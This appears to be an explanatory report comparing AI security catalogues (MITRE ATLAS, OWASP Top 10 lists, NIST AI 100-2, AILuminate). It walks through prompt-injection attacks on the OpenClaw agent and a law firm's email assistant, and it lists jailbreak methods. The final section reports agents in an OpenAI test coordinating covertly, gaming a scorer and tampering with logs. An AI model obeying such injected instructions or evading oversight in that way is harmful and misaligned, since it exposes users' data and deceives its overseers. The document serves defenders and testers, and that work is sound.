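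### The OpenClaw investigation

In February 2026 MITRE used ATLAS to analyse new attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can carry out tasks across a user's accounts and computers without constant supervision. MITRE (2026) examined four cases dated between 25 January and 3 February and published its report on 9 February, six days after the latest case.

In one case, a security researcher showed that a single click on a link to a malicious web page was enough for an attacker to take over the computer running the agent. The main steps fit the techniques in MITRE's report as follows.

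| Step | ATLAS tactic | ATLAS technique |
|---|---|---|
| The user follows a link to the attacker's page | Execution | User Execution: Malicious Link |
| The page changes the agent's settings and turns off requests for the user's approval | Defense Evasion | Modify AI Agent Configuration |
| The attacker runs commands outside the isolated environment meant to contain the agent | Privilege Escalation | Escape to Host |

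The page reached OpenClaw's settings through a weakness in how the software accepted connections, so the attacker did not have to manipulate the model. The flaw received a number in the public register of software vulnerabilities. MITRE listed the defences for all three techniques as "still under investigation".

In another case, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer did attack through the model, by hiding instructions in a web page and disguising them as part of the agent's own control system. The agent ran a script that added lasting instructions to its future prompts, after which the attacker could send it new orders from a remote server. One of the remaining two cases involved control panels that users had left open to the internet, and the other involved a malicious add-on, or "skill", in a public registry. The researchers who made the skill exploited flaws in the registry's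 interface to give it more than 4,000 downloads in an hour, which made it look trustworthy.

ATLAS was useful here because it let MITRE describe four quite different attacks in the same terms and see that prompt injection, misuse of the agent's tools and changes to its settings recurred. MITRE counted seven new techniques, but techniques named in the September 2025 release, such as AI Agent Context Poisoning and Modify AI Agent Configuration, also applied to OpenClaw.

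The four attacks are weaker evidence of what attackers prefer, because security researchers, not criminals or spies, found or demonstrated all of them. A technique might recur in the researchers' work because it is easy to demonstrate, or because they had read one another's findings. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, nevertheless wrote that the team had found "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". MITRE proposed using maturity as a proxy for how likely an attack is in the real world, but four demonstrations in ten days are a weak basis for that.

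### Can ATLAS repeat ATT&CK's success?

In the OpenClaw cases and the Microsoft exercise, the systems were real, but the attackers were researchers or the owner's own staff. CyberDefenders' description of ATLAS's case studies as "real attacks on real systems, not hypotheticals" therefore needs qualifying. MITRE's maturity ratings give a better idea of how much of the catalogue rests on actual incidents.

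MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for the July release, lists techniques in numerical order. MITRE rates 35 of the first 77 techniques and sub-techniques (45%) as realized, meaning it had evidence that real attackers had used them. It rates another 30 as demonstrated and 12 as feasible. Eleven of the 35 realized entries apply only to ordinary company systems. They include renting servers, using stolen accounts and copying files from a computer, all of which intruders did long before they attacked AI systems.

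The first 77 entries leave out most of the agent techniques, which have higher numbers. In the OpenClaw report, MITRE rated most of those techniques as demonstrated. Two exceptions, which it rated as realized, were tampering with AI software before it reaches the user and stealing data through an agent's tools.

ATLAS has a lower bar for entry than ATT&CK, which includes only repeatedly verified behaviour. If MITRE had waited for a record of criminal attacks on agents, testers would have had no common name for context poisoning while companies were already installing agents. But the lower bar also makes the catalogue a weaker guide to priorities. A tester who gives every technique equal time may spend hours on an attack that nobody outside a laboratory has tried. The maturity field helps, although "realized" shows only that at least one attacker has used a technique, not how often it is used.

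More incident reports would improve the evidence, and organisations can share them through a database that MITRE runs. Reports might come from the 16 organisations that Cunningham and Dotter thank for their part in a project that began in 2024. The project produced more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. Five of the organisations are banks, including JPMorganChase and Lloyds, and several others, such as CrowdStrike and Fortinet, sell security products. These organisations can see attacks on the AI systems they use or protect. Microsoft is among the 16, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not. Model developers see misuse that their customers cannot, and some of that knowledge reaches ATLAS through publications, such as an account by Anthropic cited in the entry on services that resell access to AI models.

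Security companies have a commercial interest in ATLAS too. A company that helps to name a technique can later advertise that its product covers it, as vendors did with ATT&CK. The warnings about coverage apply to ATLAS as well, although a company's commercial interest doesn't make a technique less real.

ATLAS is at an earlier stage of adoption. In April 2026, the consultancy Thoughtworks placed it in the "Assess" category of its technology guide (*MITRE ATLAS*, 2026), meaning that companies should explore it before committing to it. Thoughtworks valued the shared vocabulary because teams without one often overlooked security risks or reduced them to "a checkbox exercise". Teams that share the vocabulary may still apply it inconsistently. Researchers could test this by giving several teams the same record of an attack and comparing their labels, which would avoid the main weakness in the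 comparison of detection products.

Frequent changes could make ATT&CK and ATLAS harder to use consistently. MITRE updates ATT&CK twice a year, and Bergeron and Robbins (2025) warn in *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID* that tools built for one version go out of date when the next appears. ATLAS now changes up to twelve times a year. Even among its 77 low-numbered entries, nine date from 2026. Names change too, as when "LLM Plugin Compromise" became "AI Agent Tool Invocation" in September 2025. Two testers who use ATLAS a few months apart may therefore label the same attack differently, so their reports need to state which release they used.

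The meaning of an ATT&CK number can also change. In April 2026, version 19 of ATT&CK split Defense Evasion into two tactics. According to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026), the old number, TA0005, now stands for Stealth, in which the attacker hides among normal activity. Defense Impairment, in which the attacker disables or damages security measures, received a new number. Positive Technologies lists deleting logs under Defense Impairment, so the third step of the Windows intrusion above would probably no longer belong under TA0005. In July, ATLAS still had a single Defense Evasion tactic, which was broader than the TA0005 tactic it linked to.

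In version 20 of ATT&CK, released in October 2026, MITRE added what it calls "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" to the part on company networks. It also added an entry on a campaign in which attackers used AI to help them breach Mexican government systems. ATLAS already had entries for attackers who use AI, including one for obtaining generative AI tools and one for generating malicious commands, so the same behaviour may now belong in both catalogues.

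Attacks on agents often combine a weakness in the AI system with an ordinary intrusion, as the OpenClaw cases did, and defenders who already use ATT&CK will find it easier to record AI techniques there. ATLAS could still be where MITRE names new attacks early, based on research, while ATT&CK adds those that investigators repeatedly observe. MITRE would need to keep the links between the two catalogues up to date. Otherwise, one team could file an attack under ATLAS and another could file the same attack under ATT&CK, and a comparison of their reports would show no overlap.

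## The OWASP Top 10 lists, from web applications to AI agents

Each of OWASP's Top 10 lists ranks ten broad kinds of risk, with the most serious first, so a developer with little time knows where to start. A tester can look up an attack in MITRE's catalogues, but they don't rank their entries by importance.

MITRE can add a technique without removing another, but an OWASP list has only ten entries, so adding one means dropping an old one or merging two. An entry can also fall in rank just because others rose above it. OWASP's categories are also broader. Its prompt injection entry, for example, includes jailbreaks, which ATLAS lists as a separate technique.

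### The web list, 2003 to 2025

OWASP started its list for web applications in 2003 and now revises it every three or four years. The 2025 edition is the eighth, according to NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), a review written for penetration testers. Its ten entries, in order, are:

1. Broken Access Control
2. Security Misconfiguration
3. Software Supply Chain Failures
4. Cryptographic Failures
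5. Injection
6. Insecure Design
7. Authentication Failures
8. Software or Data Integrity Failures
9. Logging and Alerting Failures
10. Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions

The ranks are weak evidence of whether a problem is getting better or worse. Cryptographic Failures, Injection and Insecure Design held places two to four in 2021 and four to six in 2025. CPO Magazine reports that the researchers attribute the drop partly to better design and threat modelling. But two other categories moved above them, which would push all three down two places even if nothing had improved.

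OWASP's choice of entries caused a dispute in 2017. The April draft added a category, Insufficient Attack Protection, for applications that fail to detect and block attacks as they happen. Critics objected that this was a missing defence, not a flaw, and that companies selling such defences stood to gain from it. OWASP dropped the category, changed the project's leadership, asked for more data and surveyed practitioners. The final edition, published in November, drew on more than 40 data submissions and over 500 survey responses. OWASP used the survey to choose two of the ten entries.

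OWASP kept that division for the 2025 edition, taking eight categories from test data and two from the survey, as the technology company Kapernikov explains. SecurityBrief US reports that the data covered more than 2.8 million applications tested between 2020 and 2024. According to longform.social's *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list*, the data came from about a dozen organisations, and 221 experts answered the survey.

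OWASP picks the eight by incidence rate, the percentage of applications that have at least one instance of a weakness. Suppose testers examine 100 applications. One weakness appears 500 times in a single application, and another appears once in each of 40 applications. A raw count would rank the first higher, 500 to 40, but its incidence rate is only 1%, compared with 40% for the second. Using this rate prevents one badly written application, or one tool that reports every copy of a flaw, from dominating the list.

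The survey makes up for a different weakness in the data. Test results lag behind new problems because testers have to know how to look for a flaw before they can report it. Practitioners may notice those problems sooner, but their worries are harder to check. In 2025 OWASP added a section on misplaced trust in AI-generated code, outside the main ten. Tanya Janca, a lead author, said the team had no data showing that such code caused significantly more risk and had relied on feedback and professional experience.

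OWASP calls the list a "standard awareness document" rather than a testing standard, though it acknowledges that the list has become a "pseudo standard" for compliance, education and vendors' tools. OWASP warned in the 2021 edition that anyone using the list as a coding or testing standard should treat it as a bare minimum. An entry such as Insecure Design names a risk but gives testers no specific step to carry out. For testing against specific controls, OWASP publishes the much longer Application Security Verification Standard.

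### Three editions for language models

OWASP published its first Top 10 for applications built on large language models (LLMs) in 2023. The second edition, labelled 2025, is dated November 2024. The third, *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026), appeared in August 2026 with contributions from hundreds of specialists. The table gives the 2026 ranking and traces each entry through the earlier editions, using a comparison by Respan (2026), a company that sells AI testing software.

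| 2026 | 2025 | 2023 | Entry in 2026 | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Prompt Injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Confidential data leaves through an unauthorised channel |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | Excessive Agency | The system has more tools, permissions or freedom than its job requires, and a wrong or manipulated output does damage |
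| 4 | 3 | 5 | Supply Chain | A model, dataset or component from outside is compromised or is not what its supplier claimed |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | Data and Model Poisoning | An attacker corrupts the model or the data it learns from or retrieves |
| 6 | 10 | 4 | Unbounded Consumption | Unlimited requests run up costs, overload the service or let someone copy the model |
| 7 | 9 | 9 | Misinformation | A person or program acts on a believable but wrong answer |
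| 8 | 7 | – | Hidden Context Exposure | An outsider extracts instructions or other material that the application gives the model out of the user's sight |
| 9 | 8 | – | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | The search by similarity that selects text for the model leaks documents or returns corrupted ones |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | Improper Output Handling | Another program uses the model's output without checking it, for instance by running it as code |

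Several entries changed in both name and scope. Overreliance, the 2023 entry, emphasized users who trusted the model too much. It is now Misinformation, which is about the output and what depends on it. OWASP merged Model Theft into Unbounded Consumption and split Insecure Plugin Design between Excessive Agency and Supply Chain.

In 2026 OWASP broadened its entry on prompt injection. Wiz's *OWASP LLM top 10* explains that the 2025 edition distinguished direct injection, which an attacker types to the model, from indirect injection, which arrives in a document or web page. The 2026 entry also covers instructions hidden in images, audio and video. It puts more emphasis on the effects of an injection, which may stay in an agent's memory and affect later sessions, or lead the agent to act in another system.

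OWASP renamed System Prompt Leakage to Hidden Context Exposure. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user types anything. An application may also give the model descriptions of its tools, company policies retrieved from a database and rules for approving a request, all hidden from the user. The old name suggested that only the system prompt mattered. OWASP now advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover all of this material, so it should never contain a password. A leak can expose anything from harmless wording to details that help an attacker run code, and its severity varies accordingly.

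Improper Output Handling fell furthest, although its scope grew to include insecure code written by AI assistants. Security engineer Advait Patel told ReversingLabs that the drop was "a relative move on a crowded list" and that the risk had not shrunk. A company that tracks an entry's rank across editions is therefore comparing its position among different sets of risks, and sometimes under different definitions.

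The labels also change meaning between editions. LLM06 meant Excessive Agency in 2025 and means Unbounded Consumption in 2026, so a report that gives the number without the year is ambiguous. It was also hard at first to tell which edition was current. Eric (2026) reported in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, an overview on a Taiwanese technology site, that on 12 August OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest, more than a week after the new one had appeared elsewhere on OWASP's website.

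### How OWASP combined votes with incidents

Earlier editions of the LLM list rested on practitioners' judgement alone. For the 2026 edition, the project gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm done by AI. It built classifiers, programs that read each record and assign it to a category, and 6,639 records had enough detail to classify. Practitioners' votes counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the records for one-quarter. The project's leaders said a single noisy year of data should not overturn the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

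Invented scores show what those weights do. Suppose the vote and the incident record each give a category between 0 and 10 points, so that

combined score = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents

A category with 10 points from voters and 1 from the incident record scores 7.75, while one with 2 points from voters and 10 from the record scores 4.0. Counting incidents raises the second category's score from 2 to 4, but it is still far below the first's. The two would tie only if incidents made up about 47% of the weight.

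Prompt Injection resembles the first category and Misinformation the second. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported that Prompt Injection would have missed the top ten on raw incident counts, but voters put it first and it stayed there. Voters placed Misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident record, and it rose two places to seventh.

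Measured data has much more influence on the web list, where it determines eight of the ten places. OWASP has reasons for the difference. It has decades of web tests to draw on, while Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, said that 2026 was the first year with enough incidents to affect decisions. But Prompt Injection's first place, the finding readers are most likely to remember, comes from the vote and contradicts the count.

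### The list for agents

OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. According to OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025), more than 100 researchers and practitioners contributed over more than a year, and a review board with members from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute evaluated the result. The ten entries are:

1. Agent Goal Hijack: an attacker redirects an agent to a different goal, often through text that it reads while working.
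2. Tool Misuse and Exploitation: an agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way, such as deleting records that it only needed to read.
3. Identity and Privilege Abuse: an attacker takes advantage of the access rights that an agent holds or borrows from its user.
4. Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities: a tool, add-on or agent from an outside supplier contains a flaw or malicious code.
5. Unexpected Code Execution: an agent runs code that its owner did not intend, which may give an attacker control of the machine.
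6. Memory and Context Poisoning: an attacker plants material in what an agent stores and uses again.
7. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication: an attacker reads, forges or alters the messages that agents exchange.
8. Cascading Failures: one agent's error spreads through other agents and systems that depend on it.
9. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation: a person approves a harmful step because an agent's account of it is convincing.
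10. Rogue Agents: an agent departs from its intended purpose and continues to act.

A support desk illustrates Identity and Privilege Abuse. A customer can submit a ticket but cannot open the company's database. An employee who can open it asks an agent to work through the day's tickets, and the agent runs with the employee's access. If a ticket contains an instruction to copy customer records into the reply, the agent may send the customer records that the company would never have let them read. The remedy is to give the agent a credential that works only for this task. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells identity software, told ReversingLabs that if a fooled agent can reach only one record, the result is a log entry instead of a breach.

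In Memory and Context Poisoning, the damage comes some time after the attack. Suppose an agent reads a document on Monday and saves a false note that a supplier has changed its bank account. On Friday, a different employee asks the agent to prepare a payment, and it retrieves the note. A tester would need to examine both days, because the malicious input appears only on Monday and the harm only on Friday. HiddenLayer's attack on OpenClaw also relied on instructions that persisted.

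OWASP divides its two AI lists by the model's role. The LLM list covers a model used as a component of an application, and the agentic list covers a model that acts, using tools and memory and affecting other systems. *OWASP Now Has Two AI Top 10s* (Utter, 2026) similarly assigns the first to the "model layer" and the second to the "execution layer". This division works for a plain chatbot, but many incidents fall on the boundary, and OWASP advises reading both lists.

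The support-desk attack is one of those cases. OWASP describes almost the same scenario under Prompt Injection in the LLM list, according to *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column by the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術. That entry also covers injections that persist in memory, which have their own entry in the agentic list.

### What the incident data count and leave out

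The incident record counts only problems that somebody noticed, made public and described well enough to sort. A company that catches a hidden instruction in its own email system may fix the problem and tell nobody. Poisoned models are also likely to go uncounted, because a model with a backdoor can work normally until someone sends the right trigger. OWASP's classifiers could not sort 1,075 records, 14% of the total, and these might also have changed the ranking if most of them belonged to one or two categories.

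Web testers know how many applications they examined, so they can calculate the share with a flaw. The 6,639 LLM incidents can't be converted to a rate in this way, because nobody knows how many applications they came from or how many attacks failed. A category may have many incidents because it is dangerous, because it affects a very common kind of product, or because it is easy to report.

The choice of databases also affects the scores. A vulnerability database records flaws in software, and a chatbot's wrong answer seldom qualifies as one, but a database of AI harms would include it. If OWASP had drawn a larger share of its records from databases of AI harms, Misinformation would probably have scored even higher.

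OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect", meaning that teams work hard to stop these attacks, so fewer successful ones reach a public database. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) accepts this and concludes that the defences are working. The explanation is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried, if victims did not report attacks or if the classifiers filed injections under the damage they caused. Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers were improving their injections faster than models were learning to detect them. This is compatible with a defense effect if the defences lie outside the model, for instance in its permissions. To test whether defences explain the low count, OWASP would need figures for attempted attacks as well as successful ones.

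The incident record also lacks data on cost. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* infers from the record that the most expensive failures involve no attacker. A count of incidents cannot support that, because a chatbot giving the wrong opening hours and the theft of a customer database may each count as one incident.

The vote has its own weaknesses, since many contributors work for companies that sell protection against the risks they rank, a concern critics raised in 2017. Constantin (2026) points out in *The hardest AI security problems...* that Wilson, who co-led the project, is also chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam. Independent evidence is therefore valuable even at a quarter of the weight. Excessive Agency has a stronger claim to its rank than Prompt Injection because the vote and the incident data both supported its rise. Larry Maccherone of Lumenize disputes that rank,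 arguing that agents need enough freedom to find and repair their own faults. His objection is mainly about the remedy and does not explain the incidents.

### One email, several entries

A law firm's AI assistant can read email, search shared files and send messages. An outsider emails one of the lawyers, and the last paragraph, in white text on a white background, contains an instruction to find the files on a merger and attach them to a reply. When the lawyer asks the assistant to summarise the morning's email, it reads the hidden paragraph, finds the files and sends them to the outsider.

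| What happened | Entry in the LLM list | Entry in the agentic list |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant followed an instruction in an email | Prompt Injection | Agent Goal Hijack |
| It could search all the files and send them without the lawyer's approval | Excessive Agency | Tool Misuse and Exploitation, or Identity and Privilege Abuse |
| Confidential files reached an outsider | Sensitive Information Disclosure | – |

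Readers will file the flaw under Prompt Injection if they classify it by how the attacker got in, or under Sensitive Information Disclosure if they classify it by the damage. If the assistant had put the confidential text into the address of an image, and the email program had fetched that image automatically, the flaw would also have been Improper Output Handling.

Suppose two testers report this attack with two labels each. One writes Prompt Injection and Excessive Agency, and the other writes Prompt Injection and Sensitive Information Disclosure. A comparison of their labels gives

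overlap = 1 / 3 ≈ 0.33

although they found the same flaw. With one label each, the overlap could be 1 or 0, depending on whether they filed by cause or by damage.

In *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2026), the introduction to its 2025 web list, OWASP says that it prefers root causes to symptoms. It also says that avoiding all overlap between ten categories is "basically impossible". Classifying by root cause would not settle the email case anyway. The assistant obeyed the email because a model receives instructions and data through the same channel, and no known defence separates them completely. The firm can't remove that cause, but it can stop the assistant from sending files without approval. A security researcher might therefore name Prompt Injection as the root cause, while the engineer who has to fix the system might name Excessive Agency.

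This affects the ranking as well as the reports. If OWASP's classifiers gave each incident a single label, 400 incidents like this one could add 400 to the Prompt Injection count or nothing, depending on the label chosen. Part of the gap between the vote and the incident record might then come from the labeling rules.

OWASP does draw some boundaries between entries. According to Respan, the 2026 document puts wrong output under Misinformation, unsafe use of output under Improper Output Handling, and checks on input under Prompt Injection. Eric describes a figure in the document that arranges the entries in rings, with ways in on the outside, impacts at the centre, and amplifiers, which make an attack worse, between them. In this scheme, the email attack is a chain in which the injection is the way in, the assistant's excessive permissions amplify it, and disclosure is the impact. Four entries,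 including Excessive Agency, have dashed outlines because they can belong to more than one ring.

The rings are more helpful than the ranking for describing an attack, but they make the ranking harder to interpret. If disclosure is often the result of an injection, the two are not separate risks to be ranked against each other. In a review of eight incidents from early 2026, OWASP mapped each one to both the LLM and the agentic list, according to Claw Times. Testers who want to compare findings could also map each finding to both lists, and record the way in, the amplifier and the impact separately.

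### A short list gets used

Defenders of the lists can accept most of this and still reply that people use them. OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) counted more than 10,000 downloads of the new LLM edition in its first 48 hours. Downloads do not prove that anyone changed a system, but OWASP's web list has had a lasting influence. In the study by Knowles and colleagues, British testing providers named OWASP most often as a source of methods. Supporters of the agentic list made a similar case when it appeared. Helen Oakley, a software security executive, said that security teams were asking where to start, and Michael Bargury of Zenity welcomed a "shared language" for the main risks.

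Ten imperfect categories are more useful than a hundred precise techniques to a development team that has never considered prompt injection. The 2026 edition's central advice is to assume that someone will fool the model and to limit what can then go wrong. The order of the categories matters little to such a team, because this advice would still apply if OWASP had reversed the first three entries.

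The defence is weaker when a supplier claims to have tested a product "against the OWASP Top 10". Someone who can only chat with an AI system may be able to test for prompt injection, but needs access to the training data and software components to check for poisoning or supply-chain flaws. Respan recommends that testers mark the categories they could not reach as untested, so that clients do not mistake them for passes. The testing procedures are in other documents, including OWASP's red-teaming guide and an *AI Testing Guide*, which also covers fairness, privacy and reliability.

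## Lists of harmful content and lists of security flaws

OWASP's list for language models ranks both Prompt Injection, which needs an attacker, and Misinformation, which can occur without one. Most other catalogues concentrate on one kind of failure. Testers who use a security list record who attacked, by what route, and what the attack compromised, while those who use a harm list record what the system's output could do to people.

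The two kinds of list have different origins. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) traces public red-teaming of generative AI partly to security professionals, who took their methods from the military and cybersecurity. It also cites public issues such as hacking and content moderation, which led technology companies to enlist ordinary users as testers. Lists of security flaws resemble the attack catalogues that network testers already had, while lists of harmful content resemble a content moderator's rulebook.

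### Attacks in NIST AI 100-2

The current edition of NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies each attack by five properties. The table lists these properties for the attack on the law firm's assistant, in which an outsider's email contained a hidden instruction to send out confidential files.

| Property | Options | Law firm's assistant |
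|---|---|---|
| Type of AI system | Predictive or generative | Generative |
| Stage | Training or deployment | Deployment |
| Attacker's goal | Disrupt the service (availability), make it misperform (integrity), obtain restricted information (privacy) or get round limits on its use (misuse) | Privacy |
| Attacker's capabilities | Control of the training data, the model or material that the system reads, or only the ability to send queries | Control of material that the system reads |
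| Attacker's knowledge | From full knowledge of the model ("white-box") to very little ("black-box") | Very little |

Each attack also has an identifier. Hiding an instruction in an email is indirect prompt injection, NISTAML.015. Typing the instruction directly to the model is NISTAML.018. This second attack appears under all four goals because attackers can use it to disrupt a service, misdirect an agent, extract private data or obtain a forbidden answer, so the identifier alone doesn't show what the attack achieved.

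The catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues explains in detail how attacks work. It describes two main ways to write a jailbreak by hand. The attacker can make the model's aims conflict, for instance by telling it to begin its answer by agreeing or to play a character who never refuses. The attacker can also put the request in a form that the model understands but its safety training did not cover, such as a cipher, Pig Latin or a less common language.

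The content of the model's output doesn't affect the classification. Vassilev and colleagues explain that developers restrict different things, but attackers often get round the restrictions in the same ways. Ignoring the output makes sense for an engineer building a defence, because blocking one technique may prevent many kinds of misuse. But it also means that instructions for a bomb and an obscene joke can have the same entry. The catalogue doesn't cover failures that involve no attacker, such as ordinary inaccuracy.

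### Harms in AILuminate

AILuminate is a safety test for chatbots from MLCommons, a non-profit association that also runs speed tests for AI systems. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe version 1.0 in *AILUMINATE*. It covers 12 categories of hazard in three groups:

- Physical hazards, which could directly injure someone: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
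- Nonphysical hazards, which may do psychological, social or economic damage: nonviolent crimes, defamation, hate, breaches of privacy, and misuse of intellectual property.
- Contextual hazards, which depend on the situation: sexual content, and specialised advice about health, law, money or elections.

MLCommons has more than 24,000 test prompts per language and keeps half of them private so that developers cannot train a model on the official test. The testing software sends each prompt on its own and records the reply. Specialised models together label the reply "violating" or "non-violating", and people check a small share of these labels. The tested system receives a grade from Poor to Excellent, both overall and for each hazard.

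The harm in a reply can depend on who is asking. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Mattson, 2024) presented an early version of the benchmark that covered typical, malicious and vulnerable users. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, the current standard also describes types of user who might write hazardous prompts, but these types are general. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) found that practitioners often neglected context when they designed red-teaming techniques and datasets, and rarely considered which population their results would apply to.

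Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that version 1.0 has other limits. It tests one prompt and one reply at a time, so it cannot detect a hazard that builds up over a long conversation. It also covers only text and treats all countries alike.

The hazard label also leaves out how the tester got the reply. A chatbot that explains how to commit fraud when asked plainly has a different problem from one that does so only after an elaborate trick, but both replies get the label "nonviolent crimes". MLCommons now has a separate jailbreak test that uses the same 12 hazards, and comparing a model's results on the two tests can show whether it fails mainly when attacked.

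### Two ways of combining them

NIST has also published AI 600-1, a broader list of risks for generative AI, as a companion to its general framework for managing AI risk. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* names the 12 risks in AI 600-1, which fall roughly into three groups.

| Subject | Risks in AI 600-1 |
|---|---|
| What the system produces | CBRN Information or Capabilities (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear); Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content; Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content; Confabulation (confident falsehoods); Harmful Bias or Homogenization; Information Integrity |
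| Security of the system and its data | Information Security; Data Privacy; Value Chain and Component Integration |
| Wider effects of making and using AI | Environmental Impacts; Human-AI Configuration; Intellectual Property |

NIST puts all 12 categories on one level, although some describe a cause and others a result. If a tester tricks a chatbot into revealing a customer's address, the finding could go under Information Security or Data Privacy. Guidance for a cyberattack could go under Information Security or dangerous content. No tester can discover a system's environmental impact by sending it prompts. This may not matter to a risk manager checking that no subject has been forgotten, but a tester has to decide where to file each finding.

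Microsoft's AI red team, which also develops the testing tool PyRIT, took a different approach in January 2025. Its scheme describes each finding in five parts:

- System: the model or application under test.
- Actor: the person whom the testers imitate, who may be an attacker or an ordinary user.
- Technique: what the actor does. Microsoft uses names from ATT&CK and ATLAS where they fit.
- Weakness: the flaw that makes the failure possible.
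- Impact: what happens as a result.

For example, a scammer (the actor) could send a message with hidden instructions (the technique) to a user whose assistant summarises their email. The assistant can't reliably tell instructions from data (the weakness), so it shows the user a malicious link, which may lead to stolen data (the impact). If the hidden text had made the assistant abuse the user instead, only the impact would change.

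Microsoft divides impacts into security impacts, such as stolen data, and harmful content, which it categorizes according to its own standard for responsible AI. A single finding can include several techniques, weaknesses and impacts. The testers only identify the risk, and the product teams work out how to fix it.

Microsoft's scheme avoids the main problem with AI 600-1, because a tester never has to choose between cause and result. But it is closer to a form than to a list. Two testers can fill in all five parts and still describe the same weakness differently, especially when the failure is a tendency of the model rather than a setting in its code.

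### The CAMLIS exercise

In October 2024, red-teamers tried out AI 600-1 on working products at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security, in Arlington, Virginia. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), who include the organisers, describe the exercise in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*. The non-profit Humane Intelligence ran it with a US government partner not named in the paper. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises WIRED's August 2025 investigation, describes the event as part of NIST's ARIA programme for assessing the effects of AI.

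The organisers chose the red-teamers from the 30 highest scorers in an online contest with 457 participants. Contestants tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser make mistakes and a film guide reveal spoilers. Anyone over 18 who lived in the United States could enter, so the finalists were not all security specialists. One finalist, who has a doctorate in the humanities, noted in the blog post *Red Teaming 2* that ordinary language was often enough to get past the safeguards.

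Four companies supplied the targets: Meta's Llama language model, the AI modelling platform Anote, Synthesia's video avatar generator, and a security system from Robust Intelligence. Two teams of red-teamers tried to produce failures in six risk categories, then judged how useful the categories had been for red-teaming.

According to The Decoder, testers found 139 new ways to get round the AI systems' safeguards. Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Testers also got systems to disclose personal data and give guidance for cyberattacks.

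Under AI 100-2, the Llama finding is a misuse attack by someone with query access, who translated the request to get past the model's safety training. Under AILuminate, it would probably be a violent-crime hazard. An engineer needs the AI 100-2 classification to know that other forbidden requests may work in the same languages, and a manager needs the AILuminate one to judge how serious the failure is.

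Neither The Decoder nor Kennedy and colleagues name the NIST categories that the testers found too vague to use. A title like Human-AI Configuration could cause trouble because it doesn't describe what a failure would look like. The Decoder mentions unhealthy emotional bonds between users and AI tools as one of the risks tested, and two testers could easily disagree about whether a friendly reply counts.

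The testers' verdict on the categories matches what the organisers already believed. Kennedy and colleagues designed the exercise partly in response to the criticism that popular lists of harms are too general for most tests, and Kennedy had co-written an earlier paper on adapting such lists to local settings. The testers may still be right, but their full reasoning would help outsiders judge the complaint.

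That reasoning is in an unpublished report. In *unofficial publication* (2025), the participant with the humanities doctorate confirmed that the group had written a report and dated the decision not to publish it to January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to the presidency. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials had held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming administration. A former NIST employee said that such studies had been very difficult to release under President Biden too. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment, so the political explanation rests on unofficial accounts.

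NIST released a report on its ARIA pilot, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), but the public has only a total and a few examples from the Arlington exercise. Outsiders cannot check whether the 139 methods were distinct. For example, four translations of one request might count as four methods or as one.

### Two failures with no human attacker

Suppose a person with advanced kidney disease asks a chatbot for a healthy diet, and it recommends plenty of bananas and spinach. Both are high in potassium, which failing kidneys struggle to remove, and too much potassium can stop the heart. Nobody attacked the chatbot, and it worked as its developer built it, so a security team using AI 100-2 would have nothing to report.

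This falls under AILuminate's category for bad specialised advice about health, but the test might miss it. If the person had mentioned the disease ten messages earlier, the chatbot's last reply would look sensible to anyone who read only the final question. Testers would need to read the whole conversation to see that the reply belongs in this category.

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The agents had coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message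 board that OpenAI had not authorised.

In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) put the number of agents at about 1,200. Each should have been working in a separate, closed environment. Within four hours they had developed a way of cheating that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting it, and also tried to tamper with logs.

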